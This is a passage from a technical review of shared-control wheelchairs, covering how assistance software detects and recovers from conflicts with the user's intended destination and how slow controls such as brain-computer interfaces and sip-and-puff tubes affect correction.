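| Fixed software share of 0.7 | The software's target, or a push above 0.93 rad/s | Never while the target is A | The user can't correct a wrong target |
| Fixed software share below 0.6 | Nothing | 0.3 s | Less help, and a slow turn if the share is close to 0.6 |
| Share of 0.8 × belief gap | Odds for A must fall below 7 to 1 | 0.6 s or 3.3 s | The user has least control when the software is confident and wrong |
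| Efficiency-weighted sharing | The user's score must exceed two thirds of the software's | 0.3 s, or never while the scores stay the same | A turn away from the wrong goal may score badly |
| Distance-weighted blend | The chair must have enough clearance | 0.3 s in the open, possibly never beside an obstacle | The user may be unable to turn away in a doorway |
| Expected cost, pull of 0.4 rad/s | Nothing if the user steers harder than the pull | 0.3 s | Relies on a fixed list of goals |
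| Expected cost, user limited to 0.3 rad/s | Odds for A must fall below 7 to 1 | 0.6 s or 3.3 s | A weak user has to wait for the belief |
| Joint probability, goal follows the joystick | Nothing if the turn is safe | 0.3 s | Helps only over the next metre |
| Joint probability, planner uses belief, γ = 0.2 | Odds for A must fall below 11 to 1 | 0.6 s or 3.0 s | Less trust in the control means later yielding |
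| Corrections to a planned path | One joystick signal | 0.3 s, while signals continue | The chair goes back to the old destination |
| Goal blending | The nearby goal must cross the chair's heading | 0.6 s | The user has to steer often |
| REACT | Nothing if the way is clear | 0.3 s | No help toward a destination |

Allowing for a change of goal makes a large difference only in schemes that wait for the software's belief about the destination to change. The other schemes yield quickly, either because they have no distant goal or because the user's command can outweigh the software's regardless of that belief. The "never" entries depend on strength, position and the software's target, so two people using the same chair could get different results.

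### Why fast yielding also passes on mistakes

A chair that responds to the first corrective push also responds to the first accidental one, and software that quickly accepts a new goal has the same problem. Suppose the user in the corridor still wants A, but a spasm pushes the joystick to the right at 0.6 radians per second for 1.5 seconds. The software receives the same five inputs toward B that it would from a user who had changed their mind. The table shows how far the chair turns during the spasm, and these figures are also derived.

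| Scheme | Turn during the spasm |
|---|---|
| REACT, clear floor | 52 degrees toward B |
| Corrections to a planned path | 42 degrees toward B |
| Share of 0.8 × belief gap, 1% allowance | 23 degrees toward B |
| Expected cost, pull of 0.4 rad/s, goal never changes | 17 degrees toward B |
| Fixed software share of 0.5 | 9 degrees toward B |
| Fixed software share of 0.7, target stays at A | 9 degrees toward A |
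| Share of 0.8 × belief gap, goal never changes | 17 degrees toward A |

The last chair in the table gives this user the best ride, although it would take 3.3 seconds to accept a real change of mind. REACT would accept one soonest but gives this user the worst ride.

Yield time alone also doesn't determine how far a spasm turns the chair. REACT, corrections to a planned path, expected cost and the fixed share of 0.5 all yield on the first input, but the spasm turns the chair between 9 and 52 degrees, depending on how much of the command each lets through after yielding. A designer can therefore let every push reverse the turn but keep the new turn gentle until more inputs confirm it. The chair then turns more slowly for a user who really wants B.

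Quick yielding also helps the user recover. Once the spasm ends, the user on the belief-weighted chair with the 1% allowance can turn it left again on the first input. The user with REACT also regains control at once, but must steer for another 1.5 seconds to undo the 52-degree turn.

Recovery is harder for a driver who keeps making slips. If 45 of every 100 inputs point to the intended door and 35 to the other, a chair that carries out every command at 0.6 radians per second turns toward the intended door at an average of only 0.06 radians per second. A 30-degree turn then takes about nine seconds, during which the chair travels more than four metres. To help this driver steer, the software has to hold back some of the inputs.

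A collision veto reduces the harm from giving in quickly to the user, without slowing the user's corrections. A stray push may still point the chair at the wrong door, but the veto limits the chair's speed toward the door frame. LUCI with REACT works this way. A distance-weighted blend instead reduces the user's control over steering near obstacles. This stops a slip from steering the chair into the door frame, but it also makes it harder for the user to correct the chair when it is about to enter the wrong room.

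## What the chair can do once a conflict is detected

A chair can yield to the user's steering and still have the wrong destination. The CoNav Chair of Xu and colleagues turns as soon as the user steers, but it returns to its old path when the user stops steering. Once the software detects a goal conflict, it can also change its guess about the destination, help less, slow down, show the user its guess, ask a question or give up the steering.

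The responses below are ordered from least to most interruption. No wheelchair study described here tests a belief reset, a dropped goal or a gradual fade, so the figures for those come from the corridor example. In that example, the software has read twelve inputs toward door A, the user now steers steadily toward door B, and the alarm goes off after 1.5 seconds, when the running score reaches 5.

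### Flattening the belief

Flattening resets all candidate goals to equal probability. If the software assumes that the goal never changes, the odds for A are still 2,187 to 1 when the alarm goes off. Flattening makes them even, and the sixth input then puts B ahead by 3 to 1. The software therefore favors B after 1.8 seconds instead of 3.9. The user notices only that the chair has stopped resisting.

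Flattening doesn't help software that already allows for a changed goal. With a 1% allowance, B leads by almost 5 to 1 when the alarm occurs, and flattening would erase that lead.

The software can also use the running score to estimate when the user changed their mind, because the change most likely came just after the score last stood at zero. It can flatten the belief as it was at that moment and then count the five inputs since, which immediately puts B ahead by 243 to 1. This is right if the user really changed their mind, but it is a bad mistake after a 1.5-second spasm, because the user then has to make six inputs toward A to put A back in front, compared with one after plain flattening.

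Flattening the probabilities fails if the same evidence builds up again. If a user on the way to the noticeboard makes three inputs toward B while straightening the chair, the probability of B returns to 96%. Carlson and Demiris's wheelchair has nothing to flatten because its software recalculates each doorway's score from the chair's position and heading, so the same doorway would score highest again in the next cycle.

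The software resumes helping as its confidence in a new destination grows, which can happen very fast. Under Jain and Argall's rule, three inputs toward one door return the software to its maximum 70% share of the steering 0.9 seconds after the reset. To avoid a second conflict, a designer has to limit that share separately.

### Dropping the disputed goal

The software can instead temporarily exclude door A so that it doesn't choose A again straight away. This also works on the doorway-scoring chair. If the user has stopped at a noticeboard beside a doorway, the software can ignore that doorway until its score falls below the 0.2 threshold.

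If the list has only two doors, dropping A raises B's probability to 100%, whatever the user wants. The list therefore needs the "none of these" option. Suppose that option started at 10%, as before, and the software doesn't allow for a changed goal. When it drops A, "none of these" is about five times as likely as B, because the twelve earlier inputs toward A also count against B. The software then helps toward neither door until three more inputs toward B make B more likely than "none of these".

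A false alarm makes the chair drop the correct door as a goal. For the driver with tremor, a score of 5 gives a false alarm every 19 seconds. If the chair drops the goal for ten seconds each time, the correct door is missing about a third of the time. Software that chooses among many short paths has to drop a whole group of them, because if it drops only one, a neighbour 10 degrees away takes its place.

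A time limit is the simplest way to bring goal A back. At corridor speed, the chair travels five metres in ten seconds, which is enough to get past either door. The software can also restore A early if the user makes three inputs in a row toward it. Either way, A should return with the same probability as the other goals, because the conflict would start again if A kept its old odds of 2,187 to 1.

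### Fading the assistance

The software can reduce its share of the steering without changing its belief about the destination. Suppose it has a fixed share of 0.7 and commands a left turn of 23 degrees per second while the user commands a right turn of 34. The chair turns left at 6 degrees per second. If the software gave up its share all at once, the chair would swing into a right turn of 34 degrees per second, which the user would feel as a jerk. If it reduces its share in four equal steps, one per input, the first step reverses the turn to 4 degrees per second right, and the next three increase it to 14, 24 and 34.

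Fading out the software's control takes help away when the user may need it. If a three-second spasm triggers the conflict detector halfway through, the spasm steers the chair almost unopposed for the remaining 1.5 seconds. A driver who can't hold a line through a doorway may lose assistance between the door posts. The designer can let the software keep a small share of control for tasks that don't depend on the destination, such as centring the chair in an opening it has already entered.

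The software's share of control should rise more slowly than it fell. If it rises from zero by 0.1 per second, a user who can command 0.6 radians per second has six seconds to overrule a second wrong guess, because they can reverse the turn at any share below 0.6. A user who can manage only 0.3 radians per second has a little over four seconds. The share should also rise only while the user is steering toward the new goal, because a user who isn't moving the joystick may be tired rather than in agreement.

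### Slowing and stopping

Slowing the chair shortens the distance it travels between inputs and makes a late correction easier, because the chair can turn more tightly. At 0.5 metres per second, a chair turning at 0.6 radians per second follows a curve with a radius of 83 centimetres. At half the speed and the same turning rate, the radius is 42 centimetres. The software should therefore reduce the forward speed without changing the user's turning rate.

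LUCI, the commercial safety accessory, already slows the wheelchair in response to uncertainty about the floor, though not about the destination. According to the company's account in the trade magazine Mobility Management (2021), LUCI checks the ground about 2.5 metres ahead and slows to walking speed if it can't detect the ground clearly, which gives the drop-off protection more time to react.

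The chair could slow down before the full alarm at a score of 5, for instance at a score of 3, which comes 0.6 seconds earlier. But even for a user with a steady hand, slips alone would bring the score to 3 about every 27 seconds, compared with every four and a half minutes for a score of 5, so the chair would often slow down for no reason the user could see.

Stopping is harsher, and a sudden stop can be dangerous. LUCI does no emergency braking because, according to Mobility Management, it could tip the chair or throw the person out. Stops also frustrated the care-home residents who tried the earlier NOAH chair. A stopped chair should wait for new input before it moves. If it sets off again because the software still assigns a high probability to A, it repeats the conflict.

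### Showing the guess

The chair can display the software's guess about the destination, either all the time or only when it changes. A user who sees the guess can tell whether the software has the wrong destination or the path is blocked, and so whether to keep pushing or go around. Most of the evidence that showing the guess helps comes from robot arms.

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people from a university campus steer a robot arm with a game controller. The software inferred which object they wanted from the joystick and a camera on the arm, and it helped more as its confidence grew. In the shelving task, participants put bottles and condiments on two shelves. In the sorting task, they picked three items out of a cluttered group of six and put them in recycling bins. The inference and the blending were identical throughout, and only the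 feedback changed:

- a tablet drew a box around the object the software had inferred;
- the tablet drew boxes around all the candidates, with a confidence score for each;
- a voice named the object whenever the guess changed;
- the voice read out the confidence for every candidate above 40%.

Belsare and colleagues measured goal alignment, the share of time the software's guess matched the participant's assigned goal, and how often the guess switched in each trial. In both tasks, every kind of feedback significantly raised alignment and reduced switches compared with the same assistance without feedback. The four kinds didn't differ significantly from one another, so showing the full set of probabilities had no significant advantage over showing the single guess.

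Since the software was the same each time, the improvement must have come from how people steered once they knew its guess. The switch count is a weak measure of effort, though. Belsare and colleagues treat each switch as a sign of corrective input, but a user who pushes for three seconds against a guess that won't change adds nothing to the count, even though this is the worst kind of conflict on a wheelchair.

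What people liked depended on the task:

| Preferred version (25 people) | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| One box | 24% | 48% |
| All boxes, with scores | 52% | 16% |
| Voice names the guess | 12% | 16% |
| Voice reads out scores | 0% | 8% |

Trust rose significantly only for the single box in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Some participants preferred a brief spoken cue because it let them keep looking at the objects. A wheelchair driver has more reason than they did to avoid looking at a tablet, and "door A" is short enough to say in a corridor. A spoken cue would be of little use to the driver in the study by Loke and colleagues who has impaired hearing as well as impaired sight.

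The robot's own movement can also reveal the guess. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, tested this in a computer simulation and on a robot arm, and again not on a wheelchair. For each possible motion a, their software calculates

score(a) = λ · [ln P(a | inferred goal) − ln P(a | strongest rival)] − distance left after a

P(a | goal) is the probability that a user with that goal would move this way, the strongest rival is the other goal that best explains the motion, and λ sets the weight of clarity relative to progress. With the corridor's user model, the part in brackets is ln 3, or 1.1, for a motion toward A and zero for a motion straight ahead. The chair would therefore turn toward its chosen door early to show the user its choice, instead of waiting until the paths to the two doors split.

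In the simulation, 20 people steered a dot toward one of two goals that lay in almost the same direction. Each trial paused halfway so that participants could say which goal they thought the software had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54 of 100 trials, about as often as if they had guessed. With the parameter λ at 5 they were right in 96, and with λ at 10 in 99. The share of trials in which they thought the software had understood them rose from 38% to 96% and 99%. Some found the strongest setting too assertive.

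Fifteen people used the arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. The legible motion cut their joystick effort by 27% but increased the average reach time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

The tests did not cover cases where the software was confident but wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that clear, forceful motion could make a wrong guess harder for the user to ignore. Their blending rule adds to the risk because it cuts the user's share of control from 60% to as little as 20% as the arm nears a goal the software predicts with high confidence. If the user lets go, the software takes full control. In the corridor test, the user cannot override a software share of 80%. In a wheelchair, the rider would also feel every clarifying swerve.

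In 2018, Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris, in *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, connected a headset that draws images over the wearer's view to a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles. The headset showed the chair's predicted path for the next two seconds, the obstacles on it, a rear view, and two arrows, one for the joystick command and one for the corrected command. It didn't show a predicted destination because the chair didn't infer one.

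Sixteen able-bodied people wore the headset and drove a course four times. Half of them saw the images during the first three laps. The group without images was faster on every lap. Many participants misunderstood the arrows and asked whether they were supposed to match the corrected one. The path and obstacle markers scored 2.4 out of 5, partly because they appeared on the floor, outside the headset's narrow field of view. The rear view scored 4.1, and people who had it turned their heads less when reversing.

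Zolotas and Demiris (2020), in *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, report that a later version of the display, with eye tracking, shortened recovery from adverse events that arise when the user and the chair expect different things. This is the closest evidence from wheelchairs that a display speeds up recovery, but the user and the chair can expect different things even when the chair has the right destination.

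A display alone doesn't end the conflict, because it doesn't change the steering. It is most useful when help resumes. If the chair shows door B for a second before steering there, the user can object before the chair turns.

### Asking

Asking the user makes sense when the chair has detected a conflict but no other destination is clearly more likely. The chair might ask, "Door B, or somewhere else?" The question needs the second option because the user's actual destination, such as a noticeboard, may be missing from the chair's list.

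How much it helps to ask the driver about the destination depends on how steadily they steer. If people answer correctly 95% of the time, an answer is 19-to-1 evidence, worth about three pushes from a steady hand. For the driver with tremor, it is worth twelve pushes in a row. That driver makes a net gain of only one push in ten on average, so steering would take about 35 seconds to provide the same evidence. This assumes that the driver can answer quickly, using something more reliable than the joystick.

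Asking too many questions tires people, and at a score of 5 about two in three questions would come from false alarms. Someone who has learned to say yes just to dismiss the question can confirm the wrong door.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a large language model to predict how the user's understanding of the situation differs from the robot's and to explain the difference. The user can then correct the robot. The researchers ran the system on a wheelchair-based robot with an arm and on a digital copy. The differences concern the objects around the robot and what it can do with them, not a destination inferred from steering.

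After an answer, help can resume at once, though still with a limited share in case the answer was a slip.

### Handing back the steering

The software can automatically give the user full control when their commands differ too much from its own, but that may be more control than the user wants. *Robot Trajectron V2* illustrates a conflict in which the user only wants to avoid an obstacle by a different route from the predicted one. Someone who prefers to pass a trolley on the other side doesn't need to lose all help reaching the door.

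The user can also take over with a button, which on LUCI sits on a small dashboard above the joystick. One press turns off collision and drop-off protection for 20 seconds, or until the user presses again, while a blue light blinks. At corridor speed, the chair travels ten metres in that time. The company tells people to use the button when pushing something open with the footplate, pulling in close to a van's dashboard or pressing the chair against a surface for a transfer. It says that LUCI needs an override about 4% of the time when there is no real obstacle, a figure from its own testing published by Mobility Management in 2021. According to Mobility Management, the same button lets the user keep driving if a sensor fails, and a setup program can disable LUCI for longer.

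REACT has its own button, on the tablet fitted to Loke and colleagues' chair. It turns off the redirection and leaves LUCI's protection on. The reverse isn't possible, because overriding LUCI also switches REACT off. Before the driving sessions, each participant chose one of two ways for the button to work:

| | Manual toggle | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal state | Stays as the user left it | On |
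| One press | Switches REACT on or off | Switches REACT off for 30 seconds |
| How help returns | The user presses again | By itself |
| Likely failure | The user forgets that it is off, or presses without knowing its state | Help returns in the middle of a manoeuvre |

REACT doesn't infer a destination, so it can safely switch back on after 30 seconds without resetting anything. Goal assistance can't, because if it still estimates that A is the most likely destination when it switches back on, it will steer toward A again, 15 metres further on. The software should keep updating its estimate while it is off. The user's inputs during that time are probably better evidence than usual, because a model fitted to unassisted driving applies again.

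Goal assistance needs its own switch for the same reason that REACT does. With goal assistance off and collision protection on, the chair still slows or stops before walls, people and drop-offs, but it no longer corrects the user's aim at a doorway, reduces steering or stops a steering slip from turning the chair toward the wrong room. For some drivers that is a big loss. The sip-and-puff driver in Loke and colleagues' study had far more safety incidents with LUCI alone than with LUCI and REACT together.

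The user must also be able to press the override. A person with no hand function can't reach a button above a joystick, so Loke and colleagues made it possible to move both functions to external switches placed to suit the user. A driver who doesn't know that the chair is adding steering has no reason to look for a button, and may blame a faulty joystick or their own hand. A driver with cognitive impairment may forget from one day to the next that the chair provides this help. LUCI's light blinks when its protection is off, but a chair should also show when goal assistance is on.

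### One recovery in the corridor

The following sequence combines these responses for a driver who has occasional spasms. The designer chose an estimator that assumes the goal never changes, because it gives the steadiest ride during a spasm, and relies on the alarm to detect real changes of mind. The software has a 0.7 share of the steering, and collision protection stays on throughout. The figures are illustrative.

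| Time since the change of mind | What the software does | How the chair turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 1.2 s | Counts four inputs toward B and keeps steering to A | Left, 6 degrees per second |
| 1.5 s | Alarm. Drops A, sets B and "none of these" level, halves the speed, starts to fade and shows "You are steering" | Right, 4 degrees per second |
| 1.8 to 2.1 s | Continues to fade | Right, 14 and then 24 degrees per second |
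| 2.4 s | Has no share left. B leads "none of these" by almost 6 to 1, so the tablet shows door B and the speed returns to normal | Right, 34 degrees per second |
| 3.4 s onward | Starts to help toward B, adding 0.1 to its share each second up to 0.4 | As the user steers, with growing help |
| 11.5 s | Puts A back on the list, level with "none of these" | Unchanged |

By 2.4 seconds, the chair has travelled about a metre and faces within about a degree of the direction it faced when the user changed their mind. Without the alarm, it would have kept turning left for 3.9 seconds and almost two metres.

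The same sequence works for a user who was only turning away from A and then drives straight on to the noticeboard. Three inputs toward neither door put "none of these" ahead by almost 5 to 1, so the software leaves the steering to the user. If a spasm caused the alarm and the user still wants A, three inputs in a row toward A restore it as the destination. That takes 0.9 seconds at best and 2.7 on average, during which the user steers alone. If no option is clearly ahead three seconds after the alarm, the chair asks the user.

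A designer has to be able to defend each number:

| Choice | Value here | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm level | 5 | A level of 4 reacts up to 0.3 seconds sooner but gives three times as many false alarms |
| Fade | To zero in 0.9 s | A driver who can't get through a doorway alone needs some help left |
| Time off the list | 10 s | After a false alarm, the right door is the one missing |
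| Limit on returning help | 0.4 | It has to stay below the share this driver can overrule, which is 0.43 for someone limited to 0.3 radians per second |
| Wait before asking | 3 s | A driver with tremor would benefit from an earlier question |

Recordings of the driver can show how long their spasms last and how hard they can turn, but not whether they would rather answer a question or steer for ten seconds without help. The driver has to choose, as Loke and colleagues' participants chose between the toggle and the opt-out.

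## Correcting the chair by breath, head, switch or brain signal

In the recovery sequence, the driver set off the alarm with five joystick pushes in 1.5 seconds. Someone who steers by brain signals may need half a minute to send five commands, and the chair may well misread one of them. A breath tube or headrest switch is faster but offers only a few commands. With any of these controls, the software's wrong guess about the destination takes longer to correct, and it is harder for the software to distinguish an objection from an error.

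### What each control can send

A sip-and-puff tube has only four commands. When forward motion is latched, the chair keeps rolling while the driver changes commands. If the change takes one second, the chair travels half a metre at the corridor speed before the correction starts.

A head array typically has three switches. In the simulator study by Ezeh and colleagues, both the head array and the tube could command only eight directions (forward, back, left, right and the diagonals).

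Sinyukov and Padır's *A novel shared position control method for robot navigation via low throughput human-machine interfaces* describes a scanning interface for people who can work only one switch. It displays the options one at a time until the user presses the switch. If it shows four options for one second each, a driver who misses the right moment has to wait four seconds for that option to come round again, and a chair moving at half a metre per second travels two metres in that time.

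A brain-computer interface (BCI) needs no movement. With some BCIs, the user performs a different mental task for each command, such as imagining a movement of the left hand or doing arithmetic. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán and colleagues, 2007) describes one that chose between forward, left and right twice a second. Two able-bodied beginners drove a simulated wheelchair with it over five days and said aloud which way they meant to go. For one, the BCI's top choice matched the stated direction 57% of the time on the first day and 64% on the fifth. For the other, the figure rose from 47% on the first day to 63% on the third, then declined.

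Other BCIs show symbols on a screen and detect the P300, a brain response to the symbol the user is attending to. *Mobile Robot Assisted Navigation based on Collaborative Control* (Lopes, 2012) used seven symbols, mostly direction arrows. The system repeated the stimuli two to five times before selecting a command, and each extra repetition added about 1.2 seconds. Most users needed 5.9 seconds per command. On average, the system identified 77% of commands correctly in one driving task and 88% in another.

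The table converts these figures into evidence, assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong commands. The joystick is the made-up one from the corridor example.

| Control | Commands | Time per command | Read correctly | Evidence per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor joystick | 3 | 0.3 s | 60% | 3 to 1 |
| Mental-task BCI | 3 | 0.5 s | 47–64% | 1.7 to 3.6 to 1 |
| P300 BCI | 7 | 3.4–7.1 s | 77–88% | 20 to 44 to 1 |

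A P300 command at 44 to 1 gives as much evidence as three to four joystick pushes, but it takes about six seconds and the pushes take one. The mental-task BCI looks almost as fast as the joystick but is much slower in practice, because each decision uses the last second of brain signal and so shares half its data with the one before. Counting every decision as fresh evidence repeats the mistake the software makes when a sleeve catches the joystick. The user also needs time to switch between mental tasks. Vanacker and colleagues found that the chair kept driving during the switch and sometimes passed the side corridor the user wanted.

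Even a simple turn is slow with a BCI. In the 2009 simulation by Demeester and colleagues, each left or right command turned the chair by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, so a right-angle turn took 16 correct commands, or eight seconds. If the BCI decodes 55% of commands correctly and its errors are evenly split, the same turn takes about 48 commands and 24 seconds. The mistaken forward commands would also move the chair about two metres while the user was trying to turn on the spot.

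These BCI figures date from 2007 and 2012, and newer decoders may do better. For breath tubes and head arrays, designers have to measure each user's error rate, as Gopinath and colleagues did with sip-and-puff.

### The corridor correction at three seconds a decision

Suppose the user in the corridor steers with a BCI that only has to choose between door A and door B and is right 75% of the time. The BCI is then three times as likely to choose B when the user wants B as when the user wants A. This is the same ratio as for one joystick push, but the BCI makes only one choice every three seconds.

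With the 1% allowance for a changed goal, it takes four inputs to put B ahead. A joystick user gives them in 1.2 seconds, while the chair moves 0.6 metres. A BCI user needs 12 seconds, and at the corridor speed the chair moves 6 metres in that time. That is twice the distance to the doors in the version of the corridor that ends in a wall 3 metres ahead.

In the best case, correcting the chair takes four correct decisions in a row, but a brain-computer interface that is right 75% of the time achieves this less than a third of the time. Because each error undoes earlier progress, a correction takes about seven decisions on average, or 21 seconds, during which the chair travels more than 10 metres.

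The software can respond sooner if it assumes that the user changes goal more often. With one decision every three seconds, the assumed 1% chance of a change at each decision means one change every five minutes on average. Keeping the joystick's rate of one change every 30 seconds requires a 10% chance at each decision.

| Allowance per decision | Fastest correction | Average correction | Errors alone reverse the belief about once in |
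|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 s, 6 m | 21 s, 10.5 m | 17 minutes |
| 10% | 6 s, 3 m | 9 s, 4.5 m | 1 minute |

The last column counts only unbroken runs of wrong decisions, so the true interval is somewhat shorter. With the 10% allowance, the software cannot distinguish two errors in a row from a change of mind. Waiting for a third decision would resolve the ambiguity but add three seconds to every real correction, whereas a joystick user can resolve it in 0.3 seconds.

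Driving at half speed would cut the 6 metres to 3, and stopping would cut it to zero. It therefore makes sense for a chair that takes BCI commands to stop before a fork until the direction is settled, while a joystick chair could keep rolling.

### Letting the room overrule the decoder

Vanacker and colleagues used the surroundings to catch BCI errors. Their software searched a laser scan for openings wide enough for the chair and gave each steering command a probability according to whether it led toward one. It then multiplied that by the probability from the BCI:

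P(command) = P from brain signals × P from surroundings

The chair multiplied each command's probability from the BCI by its probability from the surroundings, and the command with the highest product drove the motors. Suppose there are openings ahead and to the left and a wall on the right, so the surroundings give 0.5 to forward, 0.5 to left and zero to right. If the BCI misreads the user and gives 0.8 to right, 0.12 to left and 0.08 to forward, the products are 0 for right, 0.06 for left and 0.04 for forward, and the chair turns left. Averaging the two sets of probabilities would have sent it right, into the wall.

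The filter keeps no estimate of a distant destination, so a user who changes their mind from one opening to another has no old evidence to overcome. But a direction multiplied by zero stays at zero however clear the brain signal is. If the user in this example wants to face the wall on the right to read a notice, the chair still turns left.

The filter is also based on the assumption that the user wants to travel forward smoothly. One participant had learned to turn around in a corridor when facing the wrong way. When switched on, the filter rejected many of the commands for that turn, and the researchers acknowledge that it hindered the user in this case. They had switched the filter on and off between sessions without telling the participants, who therefore applied habits from one way of driving to the other.

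For the first participant, they report how often a session ended at the goal within four minutes:

| Day | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 86% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% |

Each percentage is rough because there were only a handful of sessions a day, but the pattern fits the rest of the data. The filter raised the share of motor commands that matched the user's stated intention by about 7 percentage points on average for each participant. For the first participant, it kept that share between roughly 61% and 69%, but it hindered control when the BCI decoded the participant's signals unusually well. The second participant reached the goal about 20% faster with the filter. Vanacker and colleagues suggest a mechanism that reduces the filter's influence as the user improves.

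One forward command from rest set their chair moving at 0.5 metres per second, and it kept that speed for up to ten seconds without another command, so a single misread command could carry it five metres. A turn lasted only a second unless the user renewed it. Participants could call "stop" to rest, but this paused the BCI and not the chair, and rests taken just before a junction spoiled the route.

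In *Adaptive Shared Control of a Brain-Actuated Simulated Wheelchair*, Philips, Millán and colleagues left the user in control unless the driving went wrong. The software stopped the chair when it came within 0.4 metres of an obstacle and steered it round obstacles within 0.5 metres. If the chair pointed more than 105 degrees away from the goal, a third function, orientation recovery, rotated it to scan for openings and turned it toward the one closest to the direction of the goal.

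Two able-bodied people drove 19 sessions in simulation, 8 with orientation recovery and 11 without. Orientation recovery shortened the route significantly (confidence interval 8 to 27 metres). The time saving was not significant, partly because the chair had to rotate to look around. The BCI classified 54% of one person's commands correctly, and that person needed reorienting five times a session on average. The other person's figures were 58% and 1.7 times.

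Philips and colleagues explain that people can drive with a BCI that is wrong almost half the time because the chair still makes progress despite occasional wrong turns, provided enough commands are right at the critical moments. The researchers had given the software the goal, so every large deviation was an error. If the user changes destination, however, a large deviation may be deliberate. In the corridor, a user who switches from A to B turns 60 degrees away from A, which is below the 105-degree threshold, so the software does not intervene. But if a user decides to go back the way they came, the chair would turn toward A again each time they had nearly turned around.

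### Waiting at the fork for an answer

Lopes built a chair that avoids the distance problem by taking commands at junctions. The software planned the paths and drove the chair between waypoints. At a junction, the chair stopped until it received a command that was possible there, normally left or right.

Ten able-bodied people and one woman with cerebral palsy drove a set route. A second task added unmapped obstacles and people walking about. Nobody collided with anything. The woman, who normally drives a powered chair with a head switch, steered the research chair remotely for comfort instead of sitting in it. The system read all of her junction commands correctly in both tasks. Her result shows that she could operate the brain-computer interface, but not what it is like to ride in the chair while using it.

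Accepting only the commands that are possible at a junction removes most of the errors. At a left-or-right junction, two of the seven symbols are valid, so only one of the six possible mistakes sends the chair the wrong way. If the BCI reads 77% of commands correctly and the mistakes are evenly spread, about 5% of the chair's turns are wrong. In the first task, the BCI read only 35% of one participant's junction commands correctly, but the participant still drove the shortest route, with many repeated attempts.

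When the chair did accept a wrong turn, it made the turn and the user had to go round again. Two of the eleven participants passed 16 waypoints in the first task instead of the required 12. One of those two completed neither of the allowed routes in the second task.

This method is slow. The first task took 234 seconds on average, compared with 115 for a chair driving the route without stops, and Lopes attributes the difference mainly to waiting for BCI commands. A person on a long hospital corridor would spend more time choosing than moving if the chair stopped at every junction.

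The software's rating of the user's skill also affected what the user could correct. It classed drivers as beginner, average or advanced. To protect beginners, it didn't let them reverse. In a test with a dead end, the average and advanced drivers backed out, but the beginner could only rotate on the spot and got stuck.

### Driving before the destination is certain

Sinyukov and Padır designed their wheelchair to start moving before the user has finished specifying a destination. A screen shows a map divided into coloured regions, one for each command the interface can send, and the user picks the colour that covers their destination. The software raises the probability of every point in that region, allowing for the chance that it misread the choice. The chair then starts to move while the software redraws the regions for the user's next choice. In principle the user can reach any free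 point on the map, so a destination such as a noticeboard doesn't have to be on a list.

The best place to head for meanwhile is the point from which the expected remaining journey is shortest:

expected distance from x = Σ P(destination) × path length from x to that destination

Summing over all possible destinations took too long, so the real chair moved toward the reachable point nearest to the centre of the probabilities. This is a form of belief-weighted averaging, which steers the corridor chair toward the wall between the doors. It does less harm on a long journey, where the early part of the route is often the same for many destinations.

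The chair took one command every three seconds and drove at up to 0.5 metres per second, the same top speed as in the corridor. The map measured 27 by 17 metres and was divided into at most 45,900 squares, each 10 centimetres wide. With four colours and no errors, eight choices could identify any square, which takes 24 seconds. By the usual information-theory estimate, errors raise this to about ten choices (30 seconds) for an interface that is right 94% of the time, and about 24 choices (72 seconds) for one that is right 70% of the time.

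The test results are consistent with this. At 94%, the software usually identified the destination on the longer routes before the chair arrived, and the paths were almost as short as possible. At 70%, identifying it took two to four times as long, and the chair reached the area before the software had done so, then moved around near the goal for 20 to 100 seconds. On a short route, the chair sometimes set off in a direction it did not need to go.

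Sinyukov and Padır recorded more than 250 trips, but the only driver was the system's designer, who used a keyboard while the software introduced errors at a chosen rate. Even he had difficulty finding the right colour on the map, so each command took three seconds. He describes some selections as feeling "like fighting". When the software started by giving popular places a higher probability, it identified the destination in half the time. Two journeys still took longer, because several popular places lay in one corner and the chair first turned toward them.

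The update rule does not allow for a changed destination, so belief inertia applies here too, and the user needs three seconds to undo each earlier choice. A small allowance for such a change would help a great deal if the interface is reliable. With two doors, a 1% allowance and an interface that is right 94% of the time, each choice gives evidence of 47 to 1, so two choices, or 6 seconds, reverse even the strongest belief.

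### Asking for the motion that reveals most

A driver who can command only one kind of motion at a time gives the software little information about the destination, and how much depends on the motion. In the corridor, a turn suggests one of the doors, but driving forward is equally consistent with both.

Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built this into a robot arm. Limited controls divide an arm's movements into modes, such as up and down or left and right, and the user switches between them. On request, their software picks the mode in which the user's next movement would best separate the possible goals. For each direction of movement it simulates what its own belief would become a short time and a longer time ahead, and gives the direction a score:

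D = w × (highest probability × gap between the top two × sum of all pairwise gaps) + (1 − w) × long-term change

The weight w was 0.5. The long-term part measures how differently the goals' probabilities would change if the movement continued. A mode's score is the sum of its movements' scores.

In the corridor, if the doors start out equally likely, three inputs' worth of turning left would shift the belief to 27 to 1, or 96% against 4%. The first bracket of the formula is then 0.96 × 0.93 × 0.93, or 0.83. Driving forward leaves the doors at 50% each and scores zero. A chair using this rule would offer a head-array driver the turning mode well before the paths to the two doors split. This example applies the formula to a case the researchers did not try on a wheelchair.

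Eight people used the arm with a joystick and with a head array, for a reaching task and a longer task that involved pouring from a cup. In each trial with the new function, they had to ask for a mode at least once.

- With the head array, they pressed buttons significantly less often than when they chose every mode themselves.
- With the joystick, they switched modes less often, but the extra presses to ask for help cancelled the gain.
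- Task times did not differ significantly, and people succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the function and 94 of 96 without it.

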